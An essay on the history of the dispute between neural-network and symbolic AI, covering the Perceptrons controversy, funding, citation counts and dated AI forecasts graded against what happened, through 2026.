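Whether hybrids have won depends on what counts as a hybrid. In a July 2025 essay, Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neuro-symbolic AI, because they did better when they could write and run code. He has since made the same argument about coding agents, in which ordinary software with explicit rules decides what the model sees, which tools it may use and when it must try again. Marcus had called for hybrids for decades while most of the field pursued larger networks, and he sees these systems as the combination he recommended.

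His critics reply that these are networks using tools, and that an accountant who uses a calculator still does the accounts. On this view, the intelligence is in the network because the network determines what to calculate and when, and interprets the result. People also built these tools for their own use long before these systems existed, and a compiler is no more a part of the model than it is of a human programmer.

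The evidence supports part of each argument. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, without tools and 38.6% with them. The tools included web search and a Python interpreter, so the gain doesn't measure what symbolic calculation adds. On the other side, The Decoder's *AlphaGeometry2 DeepMind AI outperforms math olympians at geometry tasks* notes that the system's language models could write whole proofs as well as suggest points. It takes this as a sign that such models may eventually work without a symbolic engine. The English proofs of 2025 also suggest this for Olympiad problems.

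Adding a symbolic part does not always help. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, describes a user who asked an AI agent to build a tool that would flag contradictions between stored notes. The agent spent weeks on a system that translated the notes into logical statements and compared them with a solver. It never worked, because no exact procedure can decide whether two ordinary sentences mean the same thing. Goedecke notes that a language model can read the notes and look for contradictions itself. The system faced the same knowledge bottleneck as those of the 1980s, because the solver could not be used until the notes had been turned into exact statements.

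Kautz's list makes the dispute harder to settle, because its first type covers every language model. If all of them are hybrids, the claim that hybrids work best excludes nothing that anyone is building. A narrower definition would require the symbolic part to do work that the network can't do. AlphaGeometry met this test in 2024, and so does a coding agent that has to run a compiler to find out whether its program works. A chatbot that calls a calculator for a sum it could have done without one does not. By this standard, which systems count as hybrids changes as networks improve.

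Even under the wide definition, a model's use of tools is evidence only about the engineering claim. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus argued that the human mind itself has machinery for handling variables. A model calling a Python interpreter is not evidence for that, just as a mathematician using Lean is not evidence that the human brain contains a proof checker.

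## Funding, publication counts and who prevailed when

Funding agencies and researchers had to choose between the two programmes long before anyone could run most of the tests described so far. The usual account of the first big choice is that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* ended network research in 1969. A 1988 DARPA study stated that the agency had largely abandoned networks after their criticism, and Senator still gave the usual account in 2026. People who worked on networks in the 1960s remembered events differently.

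### The groups that left before 1969

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the researchers involved in the dispute in 1989. The United States had three leading neural network groups in the early 1960s, and two of them stopped working on networks before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969.

At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group could train networks with one adjustable layer but not with two. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Their learning rule worked very well for single units in applications outside AI. It let an antenna learn to ignore a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow moved to signal processing in the mid-1960s.

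Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same difficulty with its machine, Minos. When the money ran out in 1966, the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group then built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its actions with symbolic programs. Rosen needed up to two years to get money for the robot from ARPA (later DARPA), partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

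Rosenblatt never stopped working on perceptrons. In his last years he worked on Tobermory, which was supposed to see, hear and speak. His main supporter was the Office of Naval Research, where Marvin Denicoff estimated the available funds at $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give a project hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out, and thought this was because he offered no large practical benefit. Marshall Yovits, who had funded him earlier, doubted that a larger machine would have achieved anything.

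Other causes had little to do with the merits of networks. Yovits recalled that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance, because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. American spending on science grew more slowly from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required Pentagon-funded research to have a direct military use. After Rosenblatt drowned in 1971, Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell, blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants. O'Brien said they had been worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figure.

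Participants' memories are weak evidence for amounts and dates. Widrow recalled that a colleague left for Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel was not founded until 1968. The order of events is more certain because documents support it. Nils Nilsson, a member of Rosen's group, wrote in a 1965 book that nobody had an efficient way to train more than one layer, and Widrow was publishing on antennas by 1967.

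However, Minsky's arguments may have had an influence before the book appeared. He had argued against Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, criticised perceptrons in a widely read 1961 survey, and advised Rosen's institute a couple of times. Network researchers told Olazaran that the arguments had already hurt them by the mid-1960s.

### What Minsky and Papert wanted, and who replied

Minsky and Papert openly said that concern about research funding was one of their motives. Minsky told Olazaran that network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the work seemed to be making no progress, so he and Papert set out to determine what such machines could do. Papert wrote in 1988 that there was "some hostility" behind the research, because they thought misleading attempts at practical applications were wasting funds and effort. Rosen suspected that Minsky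 was jealous, because he had tried networks himself and given them up before Rosenblatt became famous for them.

Minsky and Papert's later accounts of the effect of *Perceptrons* changed as interest in neural networks fell and recovered. In 1981, when few people worked on networks, Minsky told a journalist that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those". In 1988, after interest had revived, Papert wrote that more than half of the book was favourable to perceptrons. In a 1994 remark that Liu quotes, Minsky joked that the book had become like the Necronomicon, H. P. Lovecraft's imaginary book of magic, "often cited but never read".

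David Block replied for Rosenblatt's side in a 1970 review. He defended the perceptron as a model of human perception and objected that Minsky and Papert had analysed a first step as if it were the finished design. He wrote that researchers were interested in networks with several layers and feedback, whose potential was "still mostly unexplored". This was correct, but after a decade of work Block could offer no method of training them. Widrow also thought Minsky and Papert's book had defined perceptrons too narrowly to matter, but he had left the field and did not return to argue.

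Olazaran concluded from this history that researchers can always interpret a result in more than one way, so a controversy ends when one side gathers more allies, such as funding agencies and computer makers. On this view, the winner's superiority results from its victory and cannot explain it. But this approach rules out in advance that one side won because it had better evidence, and his own interviews suggest that evidence played a part. Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson all told him that they could not train a second layer. That was a good reason to stop building the machines of 1965, but a poor reason to conclude that no network could ever be trained, which Minsky and Papert had offered only as a guess.

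The wider conclusion then served as evidence for the other side. In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of a specific rival in favour of their hypothesis. Olazaran points out that the defeat of the perceptron had created that absence. A rival may be absent because it failed or because nobody funded it, and by 1976 both were partly true of networks.

### The 1970s

Cardon and colleagues describe the early 1970s as a winter that froze both programmes, with cuts by ARPA and, in Britain, the Lighthill report. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, disputes this. Haigh points out in a set of slides that the AI special interest group of the ACM, a computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Much of that increase probably came from the growth of computing. American bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from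 2,388 to 15,121 in the decade to 1981, about 2.5-fold every five years, against 2.8-fold for the AI group. Still, the membership figures show that the cuts did not drive researchers away.

Most of those researchers worked on symbolic AI. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, writes that the symbolic side had almost undisputed control of funding, journals and graduate programmes in the 1970s and early 1980s. Funding was concentrated, but historians disagree about how. Olazaran, citing an article by James Fleck, reports that ARPA supplied about 75% of all American funding for AI from 1964 to 1974. Cardon and colleagues cite the same article but report that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what ARPA and the Air Force spent on AI. On either account, a few officials could determine which research programme grew.

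Work on networks continued in Europe, Japan and a few American laboratories, mostly as research on the brain and memory. Paul Werbos described how to train several layers by backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but almost nobody took it up for a decade. This is the best evidence that the defeat of the perceptron set the field back, since the missing method existed by then but few people were still looking for it.

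### Revival and collapse in the 1980s

In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson brought scattered network researchers together at a small meeting in La Jolla, California. From 1981 a group around David Rumelhart met nearby, and some of its members, including Rumelhart, came from symbolic research. The group's books and the backpropagation papers appeared in 1986. A conference on networks drew 60 people in 1985 and 160 in 1986. Widrow had to introduce himself at the 1986 conference because nobody recognised him. A larger conference drew 1,500 people in 1987 and 2,200 in 1988.

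The revival followed a real discovery, but enthusiasm soon exceeded what the results justified. DARPA's 1988 study led to a proposal for a $390 million programme over eight years. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, less than a third of the proposed yearly rate. DARPA's deputy director of research called it a gamble. He said the agency believed that large networks would do well on large problems, but that the theory was not good enough to support this. The belief was correct, but confirming it took more than twenty years.

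Expert systems attracted far more money. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Governments contributed after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, which American researchers presented as a threat to the US lead in computing. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the market then failed. Companies that bought software to automate their experts' work found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, including XCON, and few other companies could afford that.

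The suppliers also struggled because they sold "shells", programs that could reason with rules but came without any, while customers wanted finished systems with the knowledge already in them. They relied on expensive workstations built to run Lisp, which lost out to cheaper general-purpose ones. DARPA abandoned its symbolic project for a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987. Of the four best-known companies, Teknowledge closed and the others were eventually sold.

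A comparison with relational databases suggests that the technology was partly to blame for the commercial decline of expert systems. Both started as disputed ideas, went through impressive prototypes in universities and company laboratories, and reached customers through small new companies, but only databases became standard equipment in business. Upkeep costs were a fair reason to stop buying expert systems, but they did not show whether a mind needs symbols.

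### The lean years for networks

After the fall of expert systems, statistical methods gained the most. According to *Between the Booms*, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, despite a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s. Elaine Rich had dismissed them in two sentences in her 1983 AI textbook, and Russell and Norvig's standard textbook of 1995 covered them in one of its 27 chapters.

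Research on neural networks continued largely outside the institutions that had defined AI. Hinton had moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. Other groups worked in New York, Montreal and Lugano. Many researchers preferred the name "machine learning", since AI had a bad reputation and symbolic researchers dominated its societies. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested. A year later, the ImageNet result improved the reputation of neural networks and drew funding towards them.

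### Counting citations

Cardon and colleagues tried to measure the two sides' fortunes by searching Web of Science, a publication database, for two lists of keywords in February 2018. The symbolic list, with terms such as "expert system", "logic programming" and "theorem prover", matched 65,522 publications. The connectionist list, with terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network", matched 106,278. They then counted the works that each set cites and plotted the ratio of the connectionist count to the symbolic count for 1935 to 2005.

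Connectionist work led in the 1940s and 1950s. Symbolic work overtook it in the 1960s and stayed ahead until the early 1990s, and connectionist work led again from the mid-1990s. The symbolic lead therefore began before *Perceptrons* appeared, which agrees with the interviews, and the connectionist return came well before 2012.

The curve is weaker evidence of what people thought at the time. Few papers could contain "perceptron" or "Lisp" before the late 1950s, so the early part must depend largely on which old works later authors cited. A 2016 deep-learning paper that cites McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 article, for example, adds to the connectionist side's early lead. Recent network papers are numerous, which should tilt the whole curve towards the connectionists. The symbolic lead from the 1960s to the 1990s appears despite this tilt, so it is the most trustworthy part.

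The connectionist set is also 1.6 times as large as the symbolic one, so its total would tend to be higher even if authors on both sides cited the same number of works. The exact year the lines cross therefore means little.

The keywords could bend the result in either direction:

- Some terms catch papers on other subjects. "Lisp" is also a speech defect, "minimax" is a common term in statistics, and "deep learning" is an older phrase in education research.
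- Some relevant papers are missing. The connectionist list has no entry for plain "neural network" or for "connectionism". It includes "backprop" but not the spelling "back-propagation", which was usual in the 1980s. The symbolic list leaves out "constraint satisfaction" and "heuristic search".
- Names change. Companies that renamed their expert systems "business logic" dropped out of the symbolic count while running the same kind of rules.
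- Statistical learning belongs to neither list, so the chart shows the 1990s as a contest between two sides when a third was winning in speech and translation.

Networks could lead the chart's citations from the mid-1990s and still be marginal in AI because Web of Science covers all the sciences. An engineer or chemist who used a small network to fit data counts as much as a researcher trying to build an intelligent machine. Wide use is evidence that a tool is useful, but not that its users accept a theory of intelligence.

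Senator counted the papers at the main American AI conference whose titles mention large language models and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Part of that increase comes from a change of vocabulary, since researchers had been studying such models for years under other names.

### Did hardware and data set the timing?

A rival explanation is that networks had to wait for computers fast enough to train them and for enough examples to learn from, whatever the arguments or allies on either side. This explains 2012 well, because a type of network from the 1980s won the ImageNet image-recognition contest that year once it had far more labelled photographs and faster chips.

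A lack of computing power is a poor explanation for connectionism's decline in the 1960s. Hinton's 1986 family network had about 600 weights and went through 100 examples 1,500 times. At roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, training took about 540 million operations. The IBM 704 on which Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron in 1958 could do several thousand a second, so it could have trained the network in about a day. That would have been expensive on a two-million-dollar machine, but a large research project could have paid for it. Researchers lacked the training method, and a demonstration on this scale might have kept some of them in the field.

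Rosenblatt's first perceptron machine stored its weights in motor-driven dials, while symbolic programs ran on ordinary digital computers, which became faster and cheaper every year. Olazaran argues that symbolic AI's connection to digital computers helped it win. In the 1980s, faster and cheaper computers ruined the makers of Lisp workstations and let small groups simulate networks cheaply.

Chauvet proposed a simpler pattern that repeats about every 30 years, in which early successes lead to philosophical criticism and then stagnation. The rounds start in 1958, 1988 and 2018. Two completed rounds are too few to establish a cycle, and the critics of 1988 attacked both symbolic AI and connectionism. The third round has not followed the pattern, because neural networks advanced faster after 2018 than before.

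## Dated forecasts checked against what happened

Officials who chose between the two programmes relied on researchers' forecasts, some of which included dates. Checking them requires the original wording, because several famous forecasts have changed in the retelling. Some came true decades late, or through the methods of the forecaster's opponents.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
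|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late, by search |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Decades late: a symbolic prover in 1996, networks in 2026 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics will find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | Missed, with no agreed test |
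| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed |
| Rosenblatt, 1958 | A working perceptron that forms its own categories | 1959 | A machine in 1960, but with a human trainer |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI will be "substantially" solved | "Within a generation" | Missed |
| Fifth Generation project, 1981 | Computers that reason, converse and translate | About 1992 | Fast reasoning on time, the rest later and from networks |
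| Lenat, 1986 | Cyc will take 350 person-years | Mid-1990s | Incomplete after about 2,000 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Partly true of reading scans, false of the job |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that objects move with the table they stand on | Never | Wrong within about a year |
| Marcus, 2022 | Tesla will not ship a car that can drive itself anywhere | End of 2023 | Right |
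| Marcus, 2022 | AI will manage at most two of five set tasks | 2029 | Open |
| Brundage against Marcus, 2024 | AI will manage at least eight of ten set tasks | End of 2027 | Open |

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon made the first four forecasts in a speech that he wrote with Allen Newell. In it he also said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to apply such words to machines without defining them. Simon and Newell replied that they were using the words in exactly the sense that applies to human behaviour.

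The blog Conversable Economist reprints the four forecasts, but its version of the one about psychology ends at "qualitative statements". That version would already have been true, since most psychological theories were qualitative. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, includes the missing words, "about the characteristics of computer programs", which make the forecast much bolder.

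None of the four predictions had come true by 1967. The chess prediction came true only in 1997, with Deep Blue's victory, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that Simon had foreseen the win but not how it would be achieved. He expected programs to use expert players' rules of thumb, whereas one of Deep Blue's programmers said it played "through sheer speed of calculation". That description leaves out the features that grandmasters helped choose for evaluating positions, but the win was still a late success for symbolic search and not for Simon's theory of how people play.

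The theorem forecast arguably came true in either 1996 or 2026. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP used symbolic search to prove the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. That was 29 years after the forecast's deadline, and mathematicians may differ over whether the theorem was important. Nobody doubts the importance of the theorems proved in 2026, but neural networks found those proofs, often with a symbolic checker to confirm them.

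Simon and Newell also wrote that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem, but most of the recent results answer questions that people had posed. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant (a measure of how the map stretches space) never sends two points to the same place. Fortune (2026) reports that the counterexample found by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three points to one place. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem to Alpöge. The matrix multiplication result is closer to Simon and Newell's wording, because the answer, 9/4, was itself new.

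The music forecast is the hardest to judge because it did not specify which critics had to agree, or how many. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint in 1957, and Simon reported that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. From the 1980s, David Cope's program recombined fragments of composers' scores into pieces that some listeners mistook for the composers' own work.

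Psychologists were slow to take up programs, partly because computers were frustrating to use. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder favoured the new approach, had run no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them spent on debugging and maintenance. Simulation spread when small computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s. Connectionists rejected Simon's theory of mind, but their networks of the 1980s were also computer programs, so they helped to fulfil his forecast about psychology.

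Simon never withdrew these predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. They were arguably right about the direction of progress, but the speech gave ten years, and anyone who planned around that date would have been badly misled.

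### Minsky, Cyc and the Fifth Generation

Marvin Minsky wrote in his 1967 book *Computation* that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was wrong, because the leading programs of the 1990s each still worked in only one narrow field. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky making a bolder forecast, that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the 1967 forecast, which Minsky published himself, is a fairer test.

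A 1986 Time-Life book reported Douglas Lenat's estimate that Cyc, his store of common-sense knowledge, would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Lenat expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading. The project has used about six times as much labour as he estimated, yet people still had to supply most of its knowledge. Language models later learned by reading on an enormous scale, but they started without any of the hand-written knowledge Lenat thought necessary.

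Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was based on logic programming, aimed to build machines that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, hold a conversation, and translate with 90% accuracy from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The government spent about $400 million on it over ten years. The project's parallel computers reached the lower end of the speed target, but the project did not meet its conversation or translation goals. Neural networks later achieved both. The project's machines were held back by a lack of knowledge to reason with rather than by slow inference.

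### What the Navy expected and what Rosenblatt wrote

On 7 July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference about the perceptron. The next day the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Brennek (2026), in *The machine that learned too early*, distinguishes this report of the Navy's expectations from Frank Rosenblatt's own claims. Rosenblatt called the perceptron the first machine "capable of having an original idea" and said that later ones would recognise people and call out their names.

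That summer Rosenblatt wrote in his laboratory's magazine that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. For the next stage, he envisioned a machine that would hear one language and speak or write another. In the more distant future he expected automatic pilots and a robot passenger on space flights that could describe new environments. He gave no dates and warned that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future".

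Almost everything on his list now exists, though it took around half a century and training methods he did not have. For translation, he thought a hybrid system that joined a perceptron to an ordinary digital computer might overcome "the remaining obstacles of grammar and syntax". Today's translation networks learn grammar from examples without a separate program, so he expected too little of networks on this point.

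Rosenblatt's one dated forecast was that within a year a working perceptron would sort what it saw into categories without training. His laboratory demonstrated a machine in 1960, but it learned from an operator's corrections. In the preface to his 1962 book, Rosenblatt blamed part of the hostility to his work on the newspapers, which he compared to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", although his own phrase about original ideas had attracted their interest.

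### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", then admitted it might take ten. Later accounts often describe this as a forecast that the profession would disappear. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, thinks that the prediction about diagnosing from images lay within Hinton's expertise, but that the advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside it.

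Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that recruiters listed 7,469 job openings in May 2026. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. It also cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Faster scanning has led doctors to order more scans.

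Hinton's prediction itself held up better. According to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, and American regulators have cleared about 1,000 AI products for radiology. Most of these look for one finding in one type of image, however, and Works in Progress reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. In 2025 Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong on timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His original sentence was not limited to image analysis, although the reason he gave, that a network would see far more examples than any doctor, applies only to images.

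### What language models would never do

Yann LeCun has been as sceptical of language models as any symbolic researcher. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, models trained on text correctly answered that the object moves. LeCun could reply that a right answer is not the same as understanding, but his forecast was about what text contains, and text contained enough for the models to answer correctly.

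He also argued that if each token a model writes has a fixed chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, long answers are bound to fail, just as a solver that occasionally makes a wrong move is bound to fail on a tall Tower of Hanoi. But models can correct their own mistakes, and when they do, errors don't accumulate in this way.

In January 2025 LeCun forecast that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use language models as the central component of an AI system. The forecast comes due in 2030. LeCun wants to replace language models with neural networks that learn to predict how the world changes, so even if he is right, the central component may still be connectionist.

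### Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people rely on a background sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as rules, so early successes on narrow problems would not extend to ordinary life. Many people remember him instead for saying that computers could not play chess. He had written that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was a description of 1965 and not a forecast. His opponents still treated his 1967 loss to the program Mac Hack as a refutation.

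Dreyfus's larger forecast has held up well for the programs he was attacking. MYCIN's mistake over the male patient is one example of their failures, and Cyc did not prevent such failures. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that networks might show that Rosenblatt was right that people act intelligently without a theory of the world. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the brain's size, structure and starting connections. Language models do not meet this condition, but they generalise well enough for everyday use, with some errors no person would make.

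### Marcus in his own words

Gary Marcus has made more checkable forecasts than any other critic of deep learning. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* argued that deep learning had to be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and should be "one tool among many". Neither that claim nor the title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, has a date by which it can be checked. The title was wrong if it meant that capabilities would stop improving, since they kept improving over the next four years, but right if it meant that larger networks would still make things up.

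He was more exact a few months later, after Elon Musk forecast AGI by 2029. In an open letter, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a car able to drive itself anywhere that year or the next, and it did not. He also listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
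- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by a non-expert
- turn arbitrary proofs in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by 2029, and others soon added money that raised the stake to $500,000. Musk did not reply. The tasks run roughly from what any person can do to what only experts can, and AI has advanced furthest on the expert ones. The last task is to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. In October 2026, three years before Marcus's deadline, AI agents did this on a huge scale when they formalised the classification of finite simple groups. However, people directed the agents,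 and "arbitrary" requires more than one success.

At the end of 2024 Marcus agreed on a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks now include writing legal briefs without invented cases, Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and a panel of judges will decide. If he wins, a charity of his choice gets $2,000, and if he loses, he pays $20,000. At those stakes, he needs about a 91% chance of winning (10/11) to break even on average. An early snapshot of the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting website Metaculus showed a 17% chance that he would win.

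On 2 September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. For the mathematical task, he and Brundage had suggested a test that required a system to formalise all 20 of 20 papers from different areas. The work on finite simple groups a month later makes "zero" hard to defend for that task, but Brundage needs seven others.

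Marcus's forecasts about method have been more accurate than his forecasts about limits. In November Alpöge, working with Claude for months, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, Marcus credited Alpöge's guidance, the proof checker Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He said this confirmed his 2024 prediction that methods that rely on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. The proof supports that prediction, but it is weaker evidence that networks need such tools, since models had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs in plain English.

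In October Marcus had been more cautious about a set of results from OpenAI. He wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that they might be a real step towards AGI or only show a clever use of Lean, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

In June 2026 Marcus predicted that an economical kind of AI, probably neuro-symbolic, would make someone a fortune, and that language models would never be very profitable. Some evidence suggests symbolic methods can be cheap. Case and Danger ran their puzzle-solving program for $0.000035 a task, though it scored far below the best networks. They also used the approach to recover known differential equations from noisy data. Marcus set no date and no level of profit, and because the leading models already call on conventional software, both sides could claim a profitable model as their own.

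### The Bengio–Marcus debate and two surveys

Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019 after a year of argument on Twitter. *The Batch*, a newsletter from a company that teaches deep learning, describes the quarrel in *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*. One dispute was over a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcus pointed out that the network moved the fingers but a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. Others answered that the network could have learned that part too with more training.

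In the debate, both men wanted machines that reason step by step and handle new combinations. Marcus thought this would take explicit operations on symbols, built in alongside the network. Bengio expected networks to acquire the ability through mechanisms such as attention, without the classical machinery. Researchers have since found attention heads in transformers that track the roles of A and B. This favours Bengio's view of how the ability arises, though what the heads do is close to what Marcus had said a mind must contain. Marcus had also warned that the limits of networks might cause funding to collapse. Investment instead grew enormously, although AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026.

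In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers which approaches would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. Of the 170 who replied, almost half chose cognitive science, the most common answer, while about 40% chose neural networks and about a fifth chose logic-based systems. Most therefore did not choose neural networks, which would soon dominate the field, and many expected more from studying people than from either neural networks or logic-based systems.

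The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities, which cannot afford the largest models, so the sample may lean towards people who hope something else will be needed. Researchers can also doubt that scaling is enough without favouring symbolic AI, as LeCun does.

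### Scoring forecasts fairly

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told some of them how it had ended, and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. Those told an ending rated it as much more probable than the others did, even when it was false. The same bias makes Minsky and Papert's judgement that many-layered networks were "sterile" look sillier than it was. In 1969 nobody had shown how to train such a network.

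Selection also distorts the record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 the site had given a verdict on five of its eleven forecasts, and one of the five had come true. The list can't show how often AI forecasts in general are right, because extreme forecasts attract more attention than careful ones. The site also files Hinton's forecast under "Radiologists obsolete", which is easier to mark wrong than what he said.

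Deadlines also bias the count of successful forecasts. A forecast about whether AI will do something by the end of 2029 can be settled early only if AI does it, which proves the optimists right and the sceptics wrong. Counting only settled cases in 2026 therefore favours the optimists. Once the deadlines pass, the bias can favour the sceptics. Someone who predicts every year that human-level AI will not arrive that year will be right until the year it does, even if they know nothing about AI. Similarly, Marcus did not need a theory of symbols to doubt Musk's April 2024 forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025.

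Scoring would be fairer if forecasters gave probabilities. One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave Brundage a 91% chance would score 0.008 if he wins and 0.83 if he loses, while one who gave him 17% would score 0.69 if he wins and 0.03 if he loses. One bet is still little evidence of either forecaster's skill, but a few dozen would be useful.

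Rodney Brooks has come closest to keeping such a record. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, and he has graded them in public every New Year since. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counted large language models as the next big thing, although they are themselves deep networks, so even a prediction written down in advance can need interpretation when it is graded.
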